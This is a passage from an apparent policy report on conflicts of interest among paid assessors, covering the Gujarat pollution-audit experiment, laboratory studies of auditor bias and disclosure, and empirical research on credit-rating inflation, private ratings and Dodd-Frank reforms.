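About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the reforms. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that helped run the experiment, reports a 28 per cent fall in emissions of air and water pollutants without separating the two.

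The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The worst polluters became cleaner, while plants slightly over the limit mostly stayed there. This fits how the Board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. More accurate audits therefore gave very dirty plants a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave slightly dirty ones.

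A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They believed the high readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The researchers roughly estimated the reforms' costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300, but described these numbers as far from definitive.

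### Which reform did the work

There were too few plants to test the parts of the reform separately, so every plant under the reforms received the whole package, and the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to do the measurements. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

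Accuracy pay began later than the other reforms, so their effects can be partly separated. From the first season, before their pay depended on accuracy, auditors under the reforms reported more pollution than auditors under the old system. Random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks together therefore had some effect without accuracy pay. The pollution figures these auditors reported then fell over the first year, probably because their plants were becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay began, the figures rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while figures under the old system stayed roughly flat.

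The jump suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more candid, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers reassigned auditors at the start of the second year, and more audit firms took part. They also applied the accuracy formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked. An auditor who saw a poor score might have become more careful even without a bonus.

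There is also tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had back-checked one of their clients, probably because they realised it could happen again.

### From experiment to policy

The Board's leadership approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and didn't introduce them until January 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor at random, and the plant pays a fixed fee. J-PAL's press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work.

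Four years later, 3ie found that no on-site back-checks were taking place. The Board's officials were reading the audit reports themselves. A former official said the Board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. None of the officials explained why back-checks had been postponed, though 3ie suggested that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might be responsible. The changes the Board approved did not include accuracy pay either.

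Gujarat therefore adopted a different system from the one the researchers had tested. Without back-checks, an auditor on a fixed fee can still save money by not measuring, a gap that Bolton and colleagues acknowledged in their proposal for up-front fees.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national public auditor, later reviewed the scheme in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. It examined the audit reports of 26 plants for 2017 to 2019. The auditors' chimney readings did not match those of the Board's inspectors or of the plants' continuous monitors. The public could not see the reports, and only six included a calculation of the plant's total air emissions. The CAG did not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they could reflect leniency, carelessness or ordinary variation between days. The plants were also large,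 whereas the experiment had covered small and medium-sized ones.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh also considered versions of the scheme, but neither had put any change into practice by 2019, according to 3ie. Odisha's pollution control board had published an order under which it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself, using a yearly fee from each plant (OSPCB, 2017). Andhra Pradesh had consulted on a version of the scheme. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had an existing system of outside auditors to reform.

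In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require random assignment and ban auditors from reviewing their own work or having a financial interest in the client. They leave fees to later guidelines. Their list of an auditor's possible tasks includes audits assigned by the project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council, a public body, to run the system (National Productivity Council, *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*). In late May the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

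### Changing one rule in the laboratory

The Gujarat experiment combined a change in who chose the auditor with other reforms. *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) tested that change alone. Participants played managers, auditors and investors in simulated markets for real money. In some markets managers hired and fired the auditor, and in others investors did. Auditors misreported in the manager's favour significantly less often when investors had this power, and the players as a group earned more. This supports Coffee's suggestion that investors should choose the rating agency even if the bank arranging the deal pays.

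*An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001) compared experimental markets with a retention rule, a rotation rule, both or neither. A retention rule makes the client keep its auditor for a set period, so that it cannot dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome report. A rotation rule limits how long the auditor can stay. Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased towards management when there was a rotation rule, with or without a retention rule.

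Gujarat required audit firms to leave a plant after three years, but false reporting was still widespread, possibly because a firm known for leniency could expect other plants to hire it. Rotation limits what an auditor can earn from one client but has little effect on its reputation among other clients. Real audit records provide a further test of rotation because they cover auditors with many clients and long careers.

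### Bias when accuracy pays

Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. If this were true of pollution audits, changing the contract should have made little difference. But the same firms reported quite differently at plants under the two systems, which suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate.

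Valuing a company leaves an auditor more room for unintentional bias than reading an instrument does. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which all participants read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The auditors later privately estimated the company's value and could earn money if they came close to the estimate of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still put the value about 30 per cent higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors.

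In the experiments reported in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), participants' private judgements leaned towards the side they had been working for, even when they had a clear financial incentive to be objective. These judgements were also consistent with what they had said publicly. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments. If they had been lying to please a client, they should have switched to an honest figure once accuracy paid better.

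Sincere bias is a problem for any scheme that relies on bonuses or penalties alone. Paying auditors for accuracy may have worked in Gujarat because they either knew the true reading or could easily obtain it. An analyst who sincerely believes an inflated valuation has no reason to change it for a bonus, at least until repeated feedback shows a pattern of error. Appointing assessors independently looks more promising here because it can prevent them from taking the client's side.

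### Disclosure

Disclosure is an easier remedy, since it leaves the conflict of interest in place and warns the people who rely on the assessor. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had studied the jar more closely suggested a figure to each of them. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the participants whose advisers earned more from a high guess were told how their adviser was paid.

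Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. Disclosure made guessers more sceptical, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess was about $17 without disclosure and $18 with it. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off.

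Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been fairly warned. The same team again found harmful effects in further experiments, published in 2011 as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning that the adviser had a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private.

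Later experiments did not always find harm. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported that *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could also punish the adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them turned it down when they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved.

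These results suggest that disclosure helps most when somebody can act on it. An investor who learns that a borrower paid for a rating can demand a higher return or refuse to buy. But almost every rating comes with the same warning, so the warning does little to help investors choose between agencies. People living below a dam could learn what the owner paid the inspector and still have no good way to adjust the reported safety factor.

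### Applying the results elsewhere

Pollution readings are unusually easy to back-check. A college can send someone to the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. A second agency can rate the same bond, but this only produces another opinion, and it may take years to learn which was right. Advice from a DPO may leave nothing to measure. Back-checking AI audits would depend on whether a second team could get enough access to repeat the first team's tests.

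The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The reductions in pollution depended on a regulator willing to cut off a plant's electricity, so accurate reports may change much less where authorities rarely act on them.

Most participants in laboratory experiments are not professional assessors. They play for small sums, with no licence to lose and no employer pressing them to keep a client. It is unclear which way this distorts the results, because a partner in an audit firm has far more to gain from a large client than a student has from a laboratory session, but also far more to lose from a scandal.

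## Statistical studies of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have produced far more data than Gujarat's pollution auditors. Two or three agencies often rate the same bond, and anyone can later see whether the borrower repaid. Economists have used this data to test the predictions of the models described earlier. They could not assign agencies to borrowers at random, so each study depends on finding a comparison in which little except the conflict of interest differed.

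Agencies divide most grades into steps called notches. For example, BBB+ is one notch above BBB, which is one notch above BBB-. Investors call anything rated BBB- or higher "investment grade". A bond's yield is the annual return its buyers expect, and they demand a higher yield for taking more risk. Researchers measure differences in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

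### Bias or better information

If an agency gives higher ratings to borrowers that pay it than other agencies give to the same borrowers, it may be inflating the ratings to please its customers. It may also have good news that the other agencies lack, because a paying borrower may show it internal forecasts.

Later defaults help distinguish between these explanations. If the agency raised a group of bonds from BBB- to BBB because of real good news, they should default about as often as other BBB bonds, but if it was favouring the borrowers, they should default about as often as BBB- bonds. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, cite S&P's historical three-year default rates of 0.51 per cent for BBB and 1.17 per cent for BBB-.

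That difference is hard to detect. Among 1,000 bonds, it is the difference between about 5 defaults and about 12, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between two such groups about one time in ten. Defaults also cluster in recessions, and even a very large sample may cover only one or two of them. Many researchers therefore use quicker checks, such as later downgrades or the yields that investors demanded. But the agency that made the mistake usually decides on the downgrade, and a bond may have a high yield because it is hard to resell.

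An agency can also rank borrowers correctly while grading all of them too generously. If it moved every bond up one notch, safer bonds would still have higher grades than riskier ones. An investor who knew about the shift could allow for it, but a pension fund that may buy anything rated BBB- or above could then buy bonds that used to be BB+. Borrowers pay for most public ratings, but these ratings still contain information about risk. Drexler and Polacek found that, among the bonds US life insurers bought from 2020 onwards, those with lower public ratings defaulted more often. This is good evidence that the agencies can tell risky bonds from safe ones, but it does not show that their grades are strict enough.

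### When borrowers began to pay

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to readers in a printed volume. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that these ratings changed bond yields, even though no regulation gave anyone a reason to consult them. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, often for ratings of the same bonds.

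Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, it rated bonds lower than Moody's rated the same bonds. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in borrowers' finances could not explain the change.

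S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this lowered borrowers' yields by roughly 10 basis points, saving the average borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose borrowers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, reached a different conclusion about the same period. After the agencies began charging borrowers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to the ratings of an agency that still charged investors. Bonsall therefore interpreted the higher grades as a sign of better information.

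The pattern across bonds does not fully settle the dispute. Weaker borrowers have more to gain from a generous rating, but the agency may also learn more from their private accounts. Both interpretations could be partly right, since an agency that learns more about its clients can rank them better and still favour them. The comparison with Moody's shows that S&P became more generous relative to its rival, but not which agency was right before 1974. The evidence also comes from a single switch, half a century ago.

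In a newer study, *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality ...*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in the company's credit risk. The market also reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study. A second opinion that the borrower could not suppress may have made S&P's errors easier to notice. The main weakness is that Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, and it may have started just as their finances became more interesting to both investors and S&P.

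Charging investors did not make Egan-Jones the better rater, however. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared its corporate ratings with those of three agencies that charge borrowers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often but made fewer downgrades of several notches at once. The agencies that charge borrowers differed enough from one another to outweigh any general advantage of either payment model.

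Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that critics expect too much from changing who pays for ratings. Lucas examined S&P's updated ratings of subprime mortgage securities after banks had sold them. The ratings stayed inflated even though the banks could no longer take those deals to another agency. This is evidence that the wish to win a deal was not the only cause of inflated ratings. It is weaker evidence that payment doesn't matter, because a downgrade would have exposed S&P's earlier mistake and annoyed banks whose future deals it wanted.

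### Large clients

*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) tested whether agencies favoured the clients that brought them the most business. It examined mortgage-backed securities, which banks divide into layers called tranches. The lower tranches absorb losses first, so the top one can earn a AAA grade even when many of the mortgages are risky.

During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded a higher yield on AAA tranches from large issuers than on similar AAA tranches from small ones, and the same was true of lower grades. This suggests that a grade did not mean the same thing for every client. The large issuers' securities later fell further in price, and the difference was concentrated in those sold during the boom.

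Large issuers may have bought worse mortgages in ways the agencies honestly missed. But investors noticed enough to ask for a higher yield, and the agencies were supposed to know these securities better than investors did. The higher yields also mean buyers were not entirely fooled, though a bank or insurer whose rules depended only on the grade could still take on more risk than the rules were meant to allow.

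Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, found similar favours in Europe. Agencies gave better ratings to securities built from mortgages and other loans when the issuer did more of this business with them. The researchers controlled for many measures of credit risk and for lasting differences between issuers, so issuers that always sold safer deals do not explain the result. The favours were larger for very complex deals and for deals sold during the credit boom, when Bolton and colleagues' model predicts the most rating inflation. Efing and Hau's working paper adds that the favours were especially large for deals with the worst collateral. The result still depends on how completely the researchers measured the risk of the loans.

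Revenue may also affect how agencies rate whole classes of debt. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Structured debt was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and it defaulted more often than other debt of the same grade. This comparison is less convincing than those between clients, because one fall in house prices hit most of the structured debt at once. An honest agency that underestimated that risk would have had much the same record.

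### Overruling the model

When an agency rates a complex security, analysts can depart from the output of its computer model. Their adjustments may reflect information that the model omits, or they may give the client the rating it wants.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied one leading agency's adjustments to 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) dating from 1997 to 2007. CDOs are securities built from bundles of bonds, loans or other securities. For each one, the researchers compared the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's model implied with the size the agency approved. A larger AAA tranche leaves a smaller cushion against losses.

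In an earlier version of their paper, Griffin and Tang reported that the approved AAA tranches were 12.1 per cent larger on average than the model implied. The deals that did worst in the model received the largest increases, and the usual measures of a deal's quality did little to explain these increases.

The deals that analysts helped most suffered more severe downgrades than others with the same grade. If the analysts had been adding good information, these deals should have held up at least as well. The model's output was also more accurate than the final ratings. These findings are fairly strong evidence that discretion did not improve the ratings, but they cannot show what the analysts were thinking. The analysts may have knowingly favoured the bank, or the bank may have persuaded them that the model was too harsh.

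Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, point to rivalry between the agencies as one reason for the adjustments. They found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If clients had only been shopping for the best rating, the tranches with one rating should have done worse. Each agency also adjusted its results upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. The agencies appear to have matched each other's leniency to keep the work, and investors paid extra for a second rating that offered little protection.

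### Competition

Fitch grew from a small third agency into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's growing market share to measure competition in corporate ratings. As Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default.

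These results match the predictions of models in which competition weakens an agency's incentive to be strict. Corporate borrowers have little room to shop for ratings, so the agencies' own behaviour probably caused the decline. But Fitch did not enter industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where companies were already becoming harder to rate.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the result with this problem in mind in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings is therefore much weaker than it first appeared.

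The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. In Xia's study, the quality of corporate ratings improved when Egan-Jones arrived. Borrowers could not reward Egan-Jones for leniency by hiring it, but they could move their business from S&P to Fitch. A regulator that wants more competition among assessors should therefore consider who will choose between them.

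### Consulting for rated companies

Agencies usually charge for ratings from a standard price list, but they may also sell the same client other services, such as rating assessments, which tell a company how a planned deal might affect its rating. Outsiders can seldom see what clients pay for these services, though India began requiring disclosure in 2010.

Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to find that agencies that had sold other services to a company rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that had not. The working-paper version reports that the difference was larger when the company had spent more, as the honesty condition predicts.

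Companies that bought these services defaulted more often than others with the same grade, and the gap was again larger for companies that had spent more. If the grades had reflected something good that the agencies learned while advising these companies, the companies should have defaulted no more often than the others.

Companies choose whether to buy advice, and some may buy it because they expect trouble. This could partly explain why companies that buy advice default more often, but not why the agency that knew them best gave them the higher grade. Baghai and Becker suggest that regulators could require companies to disclose these payments, as many already have to disclose payments to their accountants. They also consider a complete ban on non-rating services but warn that it might have harmful side effects.

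### Analysts who change jobs

Credit analysts may have a personal reason to be generous to companies that could hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, using other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark. The analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. The researchers found no sign that they inflated ratings of the other companies they covered, so general leniency is unlikely to explain the result.

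Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found more favourable evidence about these job moves. She studied Moody's analysts who rated securities built from loans. Those who later joined investment banks had been more accurate, on average, than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. But they were no more accurate than their colleagues on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten. Their accuracy on those securities began to worsen during their last year at Moody's, according to ProMarket, an economics publication that reviewed her work.

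The two studies are compatible if banks hire analysts for their skill. An analyst who hopes to join a bank has a reason to build a record of accurate work, but that incentive may change once a particular job is in sight. Banning analysts from joining banks could therefore remove a useful incentive. Rechecking the ratings a departing analyst gave the new employer in their last year at the agency would address the harm more directly, though neither study tested this.

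### How many datasets support each finding

| Conflict or pressure | Evidence | Did later performance point to bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower pays | S&P's switch in 1974 (Jiang and colleagues; Bonsall) | Disputed |
| Large client | US mortgage securities (He and colleagues); European structured debt (Efing and Hau) | Yes, in the US data |
| Discretion over complex ratings | CDOs (Griffin and Tang) | Yes |
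| Competition | US companies (Becker and Milbourn; Bae and colleagues); governments; CDOs | Mixed |
| Side business | Indian companies (Baghai and Becker) | Yes |
| Analysts' job moves | Companies that hired their analysts (Cornaggia and colleagues); loan-backed securities rated by Moody's (Kempf) | Yes, for future employers |

The evidence is broadest for favours to large clients, which researchers found on two continents using different methods. Both datasets on job moves also show a problem with analysts' ratings of their future employers, but they give conflicting results about analysts' work in general. The finding on consulting comes from one study in one country, although that study measures the conflict unusually directly and includes a check against defaults.

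The measured favours were modest for ordinary corporate debt, at a fifth of a category in the United States and 0.3 notches in India. Corporate accounts are fairly standard, and other agencies usually rate the same company. Analysts have more room to be generous when a security is complex and few outsiders can check it.

### Private ratings and life insurers

Private credit (loans and bonds that seldom trade on public markets) now provides a test of what happens when outsiders cannot see the rating. An agency issues a private letter rating only to a borrower or a limited group of investors. US life insurers use many such ratings because regulators require them to hold capital, a financial cushion, in proportion to the risk of their bonds. Private ratings count the same as public ones toward this requirement.

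Until 2021, insurers' basic capital charge was 0.39 per cent of a bond's value for every grade from AAA to A-. A reform then set it at 0.16 per cent for AAA and 1.02 per cent for A-, so moving a $10 million bond from A- to AAA would now save an insurer $86,000 of capital. The reform was meant to make charges fit risk more closely, but it also made a generous grade more valuable.

Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers most affected by the reform bought more privately rated bonds afterwards. These bonds made up about 5 per cent of life insurers' bond holdings at the end of 2020 and 10.4 per cent four years later. Among bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter, those with private ratings had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than those with public ratings, after controlling for differences in the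 bonds' terms. Charges also fell when bonds moved from public to private ratings.

Privately rated bonds yielded about 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds of the same grade, which suggests investors considered them riskier. When Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for the inflated grades, about half of the apparent improvement in insurers' portfolios after the reform disappeared.

Some of the extra yield on privately rated bonds may compensate investors for the difficulty of selling them. Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separated this compensation from the risk of default. They found that privately rated bonds yielded 126 basis points more than publicly rated bonds of the same grade. They estimated that selling an entire issue would cost roughly 47 basis points more in yield if it was privately rated, so a study that attributed the whole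 gap to inflated ratings would overstate the inflation.

Default rates still showed that private ratings were inflated. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable public ones, a difference Drexler and Polacek equate to one rating notch. Among bonds rated BBB+ or better, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches. They found no difference among lower-rated bonds. The estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds and 172 among public ones. The researchers also counted a bond as defaulted when an insurer put it in the lowest regulatory category, which includes some borrowers in serious trouble but still paying.

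A third study, *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026) by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, examined accounting write-downs. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), of the rating agency KBRA, summarise its results in a reply that disputes them. Insurers wrote down privately rated bonds more often than public bonds in the same regulatory category, but agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. This would be odd if the initial ratings were accurate, and it shows why a lack of downgrades is poor evidence of quality. The Columbia researchers estimated that the private ratings were inflated by roughly two and a half to three notches and that insurers would need about $4 billion more capital to correct for this.

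KBRA sells private ratings and has an interest in defending them, but some of its objections are reasonable. A write-down is an accounting decision and can happen without a default. The study counted a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million, and its data did not identify which agency rated each bond. Cox and colleagues also argue that the strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, which make up about a tenth of the private portfolio, so the estimate should not apply the same correction to every bond. The $4 billion is only about 0.5 per cent of the industry's capital.

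Drexler and Polacek's default data partly address the first objection, since they also suggest that private grades are inflated. But in their data the inflation is among the better-rated bonds, where the write-down evidence is weaker. The studies therefore indicate that private grades are too high on average, but they differ on which grades are inflated.

An earlier review by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates US state regulators, looked at 109 securities that its staff had graded before they received a private rating. The private ratings were three notches higher on average, according to The Royal Gazette. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reported that the gap was 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones, and that in 17 cases the private rating raised the security to investment grade. The association retracted the review after the industry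 objected. Even if its figures were accurate, the review would overstate the typical gap if insurers were most likely to seek a private rating when they disliked the staff's grade.

Small agencies do much of the rating of private securities. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures that specialised firms rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in both years. Egan-Jones, whose arrival made S&P's ratings more informative in Xia's study, is heavily involved in private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues cite 2024 research by Bonsall and colleagues that found Egan-Jones's ratings more optimistically biased than others.

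Drexler and Polacek describe private ratings as ratings that investors pay for, although KBRA says that its own income comes from borrowers, underwriters and insurers. Investors who bought S&P's ratings before 1974 used them to judge what a bond was worth, whereas an insurer that pays for a rating can judge the bond for itself and use the rating to reduce its capital requirement. In Drexler and Polacek's data, private ratings no longer predicted default once they compared bonds with similar yields. The insurers had therefore demanded a return that matched the real risk but held capital based on the inflated grade. If enough of those bonds default, the insurers' policyholders will be relying on that capital, and they never see the ratings.

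## Before-and-after evidence on credit-rating reforms

After the 2008 crisis, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union tried to reduce conflicts of interest at rating agencies, which let researchers compare ratings before and after a safeguard took effect. The main American law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, made it easier to sue agencies and required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write stricter rules for them. The EU began regulating agencies in 2009 and tightened its rules in 2011 and 2013.

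Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the rating reforms had no comparison group, because each law covered every registered agency at once. The reforms also came while the economy was recovering and the agencies were trying to repair their reputations, so ratings might have changed anyway.

### Legal liability

Before 2010, American courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech, and investors who sued an agency usually lost. Dodd-Frank let a lawsuit proceed if the investors alleged facts strongly suggesting that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate what it rated. It also ended the agencies' exemption from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in a bond's official sales documents.

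The agencies responded to losing this exemption by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required issuers to quote ratings when they sold asset-backed securities to the public, so sales briefly stopped. The SEC then said it would not enforce the requirement, and issuers resumed selling the securities without quoting a rating. Much of the new liability for experts therefore never took effect.

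Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no signs that the law had made corporate bond ratings more accurate. After it passed, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), an article in the American magazine Reason, gives the size of these changes in data from 2006 to 2012. Agencies rated bonds below investment grade 20 per cent more often and issued false warnings nearly twice as often. Downgrades moved stock and bond prices about half as much as before.

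A false warning here means a rating below investment grade for a company that does not default within a year. Most companies with such ratings survive the year, so an agency that becomes stricter will nearly always give more false warnings. Suppose an agency rates 200 of 1,000 companies below investment grade. Six of those 200 default within a year, as do two of the other 800. If the agency had also rated 40 more companies below investment grade, including one of those two, false warnings would have risen from 194 to 233 and missed defaults would have fallen from two to one. The study measured the increase in false warnings, but a fall in missed defaults would have been hard to detect during a recovery, when few companies default.

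The weaker price reactions are better evidence that ratings became less informative, because a downgrade that gives investors new information should move prices. Dimitrov and his colleagues explain the weaker reactions with a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser who fears looking biased slants its advice the other way. An agency suspected of favouring borrowers can protect itself by downgrading on weak evidence, and investors then learn less from each downgrade.

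This explanation fits how liability works. An investor who loses money on a AAA bond may sue, but a rating that was too low seldom leads to a lawsuit. In the honesty condition, the law increased the loss from exposure (L) only for ratings that were too high.

The results held after the researchers allowed for the business cycle and for differences between companies, and grew stronger as the law became more certain to pass. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, and where Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect. That comparison uses Fitch's market share to measure competition, a method Bae, Kang and Wang had questioned.

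### Other changes in the same law

Dodd-Frank also removed rating agencies' exemption from Regulation FD, a rule that stops companies from giving important unpublished news to some investors before others. Companies then shared less bad news with the agencies, and downgrades came later, according to *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017), a summary of research on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

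A late downgrade moves prices less because investors already know the news. The weaker reactions that Dimitrov and his colleagues found could therefore come from rating agencies having poorer information, as well as from their fear of lawsuits. Better access to companies would help with the poorer information but not with the fear of lawsuits.

The law also required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. *The Game Changer*, a study of companies that buy several ratings, found that these companies became less likely to seek a third rating, typically from Fitch, when a new bond was near the border of investment grade. The third rating also had a much weaker effect on a company's borrowing costs when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether the company was investment grade. A rating that determines whether a pension fund may hold a bond can move the bond's price without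 containing new information. If fewer rules depend on ratings, price reactions will shrink even when the ratings are as accurate as before.

Unrated companies went through the same recovery as rated ones, so comparing the two helps separate the law's effects from the recovery's. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the law than similar unrated companies. This is fairly good evidence that stricter ratings put pressure on companies. It doesn't show that the stricter ratings were wrong, because some of these companies may have been borrowing too much.

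None of this evidence tests Dodd-Frank's rules on rating agencies' internal controls. The SEC adopted most of those rules in August 2014, about two years after Dimitrov and his colleagues' data end.

### Data for agencies nobody hired

Normally, only the agency that a bank hires sees full details of the loans inside a new security, so other agencies lack the information to challenge its rating. Since June 2010, part of SEC Rule 17g-5 has required the bank to post everything it gives the hired agency on a password-protected website. Other registered agencies may use the site to prepare their own ratings. An agency that looks up ten or more securities in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, so that it cannot simply collect the data.

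The rule was meant to let rival agencies check one another's work, but they seldom used it to publish a rating. An unsolicited rating takes as much work as a paid one and earns no fee. If it is harsh, it may also annoy a bank whose next deal the agency hopes to rate. Agencies found it easier to publish a critical comment on a deal they had not been hired to rate.

The rule's reach was also limited. *NRSRO Orders and Notices*, the SEC's list of its decisions on registered agencies, includes a temporary exemption from May 2010 for deals by foreign issuers outside the United States. The SEC later extended the exemption.

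The weak response to Rule 17g-5 suggests that giving a second assessor the data is not enough if nobody pays for the second assessment. Gujarat's back-checks, by contrast, did not rely on a rival's unpaid work.

### A board to choose the agency

Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed an amendment to Dodd-Frank that would have stopped banks from choosing the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. A new board, with investors in the majority, would have chosen the agency instead. It could have chosen at random, by rotation, or by giving more work to agencies with better records. Banks would still have paid for the rating, and could have bought further ratings from agencies they chose themselves.

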